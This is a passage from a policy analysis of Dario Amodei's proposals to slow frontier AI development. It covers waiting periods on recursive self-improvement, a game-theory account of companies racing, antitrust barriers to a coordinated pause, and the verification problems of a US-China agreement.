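Lifland expects these waits to slow progress more than the training delay, because they would apply to every new model. Each generation would start helping to build the next one a little later, and the delays would add up. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect on two milestones, assuming the rule stayed in force while AI took over more and more of the research.

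| Measure | Delay to the full automation of AI research | Delay to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The project generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

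Even the longer wait would add much less time than the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, delaying the second milestone by a year would require companies to hold back each new model for about seven months. Lifland wants a longer wait than Amodei proposes but considers the method promising and Anthropic's experiment good practice for it.

The wait would also give evaluators time to work, but 14 days is short for that. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, and Transluce has six weeks for its pilot at OpenAI. A 60-day wait would leave time for a study as long as Transluce's before the model began to improve its successor, but a study as long as METR's would need at least 77 days.

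### What November added to September

In September, Amodei left most terms of his second step open. In November, he offered what he called an early outline for legislation, based on five principles.

| Principle | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Common safety standards, with few details | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it in-house, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
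| Testing and auditing | Certified alignment before release, by nobody in particular | Mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic volunteers, and governments should compel the rest | The same, as part of a broader law |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Limits on "unchecked" progress, with no number | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may improve its successors |
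| Pacing the frontier | Checkpoints, with an example that applies before release | Blocks on training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching gains in safety and security |

Most importantly, the rules would now apply inside the company. Amodei's June proposal and his September example of a checkpoint would have applied only at release. Under the November outline, the government could also block training and internal use, and the waiting period would delay research with a new model even if nobody had found a problem with it.

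In November Amodei also clarified what he wants to prevent. His September phrase "very carefully, if at all" had left it unclear whether he objected to the recursive self-improvement (RSI) already under way at Anthropic. He described a spectrum from AI writing code to filter training data, which he considers unremarkable, to AI building its own successor without human intervention or understanding, which he calls "full RSI" and thinks no company should attempt. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

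Amodei moved towards his critics on two other points. Anthropic's June framework would have let federal law override state law on frontier safety if the federal rules were at least as strict. In November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wrote that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, a position Mowshowitz reports with approval. Karpf had argued that companies would slow themselves down if the law made them pay whenever their products hacked somebody. Amodei accepts that they should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability alone is not enough.

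Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. This is consistent with his argument that a company can slow down much more if its rivals have to slow down too.

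## Whether companies and countries can slow down together

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and influence to one that doesn't. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The scores below are invented. They account for both profit and danger, and higher is better.

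| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
| **A races** | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

If company B slows down, company A scores 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing, because it can take B's customers. If B races, A scores 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both slowed down.

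A penalty can change this. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, and a company that races anyway loses 2 points. If the other company slows down, racing now scores 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 points for slowing down. If the other company races, racing scores −1, which is less than the 0 points for slowing down. Both companies therefore slow down, provided that inspectors catch cheats. Without a penalty, racing gains a company 1 point whatever the other company does, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be more than 1. With a penalty of 2 points, inspectors have to catch a cheat more than half the time.

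Inspection can also work without a penalty if companies can respond to what inspectors find. Suppose B slows down but will start racing once it learns that A is cheating. If B learns this after a fraction *t* of the period, A scores 4 for that fraction and 1 for the rest, or 1 + 3*t* in total. This is less than 3 if *t* is less than two thirds, so A does better by slowing down if inspectors would catch it cheating before then. Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind in June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But if each company expects the other to race from the start, both will still race.

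The outcome also depends on how dangerous the companies think AI is. If A believes that winning the race would probably end in disaster, it might score racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then have no wish to cheat a rival that slowed down, and would race only for fear of falling behind. Inspectors would only have to reassure it that its rival had slowed down too. A company or government that thinks the danger is a hoax might prefer a race to a joint slowdown, and then it wouldn't sign an agreement however good the inspections were.

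### What antitrust law forbids

American competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, in which companies in democratic countries would agree to limit their rate of progress. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, normally including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because rivals would be promising one another not to build or sell new models. A court might treat them much like oil companies that agreed to pump less oil.

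The Supreme Court made an exception for college sports, for example, applying the rule of reason because teams cannot compete unless they agree on some rules, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. AI companies would have a harder time arguing that they cannot sell AI without a joint slowdown, because they already sell it without one.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defence. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about frontier AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers could not rely on that sympathy,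 because a company that loses must pay three times the damage it caused.

The legal risk depends on the form of cooperation. Felstead's analysis, which draws on Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, suggests roughly this ranking.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses on its own | Low, because there is no agreement | Slows that company only |
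| Companies test one another's models or share safety methods | Usually low, if they keep commercial secrets out of it | Little direct effect |
| A standards body writes technical safety standards | Moderate, under the rule of reason | Depends on how long the standards take to meet |
| Companies use the same auditor, and all pause if one company's model fails | Uncertain | Could slow all of them |
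| Companies sign a contract to pause | High | Could slow all of them |
| The law orders companies to pause | None for obeying the law | Could slow all of them |

Some of this cooperation already exists. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, runs a scheme for sharing information. METR, an evaluator, now works inside both companies. The legal risk would come from a promise that a failure at one company would stop work at the other, which they have not made.

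Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an illegal agreement. Two of these, verification and penalties, made slowing down worthwhile in the two-company example. Without help from the government, the legally safest steps for companies are therefore the least likely to end the race.

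### The consumers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes such a slowdown as potentially harmful to paying subscribers.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already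 been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

The public statements look like weak evidence of an agreement, because none of the executives promised to delay a model or accept a limit. Courts also require more than similar behavior by competitors to find an agreement. The private talks could be stronger evidence, depending on what the companies said in them.

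The suit could discourage a slowdown even if the plaintiffs lose. Anthropic decided on its own in November to delay a training run. A unilateral pause carries the least legal risk, but the plaintiffs could still argue that Anthropic was carrying out an agreement. A cautious company might therefore avoid talking to its rivals before slowing down, even though the second step depends on those talks.

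### The case for a waiver and the case against

The government could offer several kinds of protection. The Department of Justice can tell companies in a business review letter whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the Federal Trade Commission can give an advisory opinion. The two agencies could also publish general guidance. In 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. In March, Felstead proposed in Lawfare that the agencies use new guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

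These measures would be quick, but they would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing. Only Congress could fully protect the companies, either by exempting certain agreements or by ordering the slowdown itself.

The best argument for an antitrust exemption is speed. Congress may need years to write rules for frontier AI, while Amodei thinks catastrophic capabilities could be months away. Companies could start coordinating sooner under an exemption that expired after a year or two, covered only published agreements and required a government official to attend their discussions. The threat of triple damages would no longer deter them, though they would still have to reach an agreement.

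Amodei asked for a narrow exemption, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad one, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. Permission to discuss safety would not let companies agree to limit progress, so they would need something closer to the broad exemption unless Congress sets the limits itself.

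In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) reject the exemption and call the request for it a ruse. They instead propose a structure for the companies' safety talks to use until "real leadership" arrives in Washington.

Some antitrust lawyers agree that companies don't need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that several existing routes give them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for setting anticompetitive standards. Another thought the big developers had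 already proved that they lack the right incentives, and wanted regulation in advance instead.

The companies have a real reason to seek a legal exemption for a binding slowdown. The law threatens such an agreement, and consumers sued within a week of the essay. The request would look suspicious if the companies wanted only to exchange safety methods and compare incidents. Structured talks could produce common tests and perhaps a draft standard, but they could not force anyone to comply with a limit on the pace of AI development.

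A law that imposed the limit directly would be better than an exemption. It would bind companies that refused to join an agreement, and elected officials would set the terms instead of the companies that profit from them. Amodei's outline for legislation in November moved in this direction. An exemption makes sense mainly as a stopgap, and only if its terms are public and it expires.

### Washington's answer on a waiver

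Some politicians in both parties want to regulate AI, but the exemption met strong opposition. On 15 September two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, rejected it at a hearing. Cruz told the companies that if they were about to destroy the world, "how about, don't" (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). In the two-company example, a company that stops alone gets the worst score and the race goes on without it, so stopping is harder than Cruz's remark suggests. His remark is still a fair challenge to anyone who asks for the public's trust while building something they consider so dangerous.

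The same day, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if the exemption is meant to cover the period before the regulation takes effect. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

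Other officials were more open. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. According to the headline, the EU's antitrust chief thinks competition itself reduces the risk. An American exemption would not protect the companies from European competition law, so they might also need the EU's agreement.

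Hawley opposes the exemption but still wants restraint. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. On 30 September he held a hearing to promote a further bill, which would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. His approach avoids the antitrust problem because each company would take more care independently. But liability would slow the race only if the companies expected to pay more for an accident than they would lose by falling behind.

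### Whether the two governments want a deal

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The ministry treated the essay much like White House policy, although Amodei does not speak for the government and the president had attacked his views.

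The state-run Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models and to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", which helps explain why Chinese readers doubted his motives. Some Americans doubted them too. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War.

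Xiang's objection is strong. In the two-company example, both sides gain equally from slowing down, but a treaty that kept China behind might leave it no better off than a race would. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) likewise believe that China will not sign a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing. Amodei wants export controls now to lengthen the lead, but the United States could instead offer to relax them in return for verified limits.

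Parekh summed up the first reactions as "Washington and Beijing pass." President Trump had called the danger a hoax, and if he believed that, he had little reason to ask China to slow down. So in September, verification was not yet the main obstacle to a joint slowdown by the two governments.

### What the two countries could check

If they did negotiate, chips would be the easiest thing to count, because few companies can make the best ones. Felstead notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has an even firmer one on the machines that print the chips' finest features. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would have more trouble tracking chips already sold or smuggled, Chinese-made chips, and computing power that a Chinese company rents abroad. Amodei's call for a crackdown on smuggling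 and remote access implies that existing controls don't fully prevent either.

Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they need enormous amounts of electricity and cooling. But inspectors would need to get inside or install monitoring equipment to learn what the computers are doing. Even then, reinforcement learning can look much like serving customers, because it consists largely of running a model over and over.

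The countries could declare their training runs and keep records, and inspectors could rerun a small sample to check that the records were true. But these checks might reveal how the model works, which is what each side most wants to keep secret from the other. Small experiments would be even harder to find because they need few chips. They also matter a lot, which is why forecasters expected Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining to have so little effect.

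A limit on large training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, though a treaty setting that speed limit would do the most for Amodei's purpose. This is a good reason to consider the AI Futures Project's cap on computing power for an agreement with China, even if Amodei is right to prefer checkpoints at home. American evaluators can work beside a company's researchers and examine its models, but Chinese inspectors are unlikely to get that kind of access at Anthropic.

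The United States would not need perfect verification. If it were six months ahead and could discover Chinese cheating within two months, it could respond before China caught up. China would not have that margin, because American cheating would put it further behind. China would therefore have reason to demand stricter inspection than the United States needs, and an American negotiator who offered only what would satisfy the United States would probably fail.

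### How the lead compares with the time needed

America's lead over China is hard to measure. The best available figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. This is an indirect measure because only some open-weight models are Chinese, though these include many of the strongest. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, which could make the true lead longer, but Chinese companies may be holding models back too. A successful theft could quickly eliminate much of the lead.

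Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities and for how long. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that a small advantage in models brings military domination, since manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. If he is right, it might be acceptable to let China match the United States for a few months in order to make a model safer. Amodei disagrees, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

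On Amodei's assumption, the United States can delay a dangerous level of capability by no more than its lead over China, unless China slows down too. Lifland thinks safety requires many years and the American lead is "nowhere near that long", but gives no number for either. The table uses ten years to illustrate "many". The two-year lead is also hypothetical and is included to show what export controls would have to achieve.

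| Extra time needed | With a lead of 4 to 7 months | With a lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The US alone can provide 33 to 58 percent | The US alone can provide all of it, with a year to spare |
| 2 years | The US alone can provide 17 to 29 percent | The US alone can provide all of it, with nothing to spare |
| 10 years | The US alone can provide 3 to 6 percent | The US alone can provide 20 percent |

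If the American lead is only a few months, an American agreement to slow down is still worth having. Companies could use the time to improve their sandboxes, monitoring and security, which depend more on careful work than on new discoveries. But they would have less time than either of the two periods Amodei hoped for, and interpretability, which he thinks needs one to two years, would probably not be ready.

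Amodei proposes slowing China down while American companies slow themselves down. This could work because the slower China moves, the more time American companies can take without falling behind. Suppose American companies are 12 months from a dangerous capability at full speed and Chinese companies are 18 months from it. If China's speed didn't change, the Americans could take 6 extra months. If export controls cut China's speed by a quarter, its companies would need 24 months, and the Americans could take 12 extra. If the controls halved China's speed, the Americans could take 24 extra.

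So Amodei's year or two is possible without a treaty, but in this example the controls would have to reduce China's speed by a quarter to a half almost immediately. That would be hard, because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have. A slower American frontier might help a little, since companies that learn partly by copying American models would have less to copy. But the controls also give China more reason to build its own chips and less reason to trust an American offer.

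If safety needs many years, no plausible lead is long enough. American companies could still slow down to gain time for negotiation, but the slowdown would work only if China eventually joined. This is why Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then seek a deal. Amodei would want the deal first, though both could accept the same treaty. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that by 7 December Amodei was willing to support a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, but warned against the United States delaying alone.
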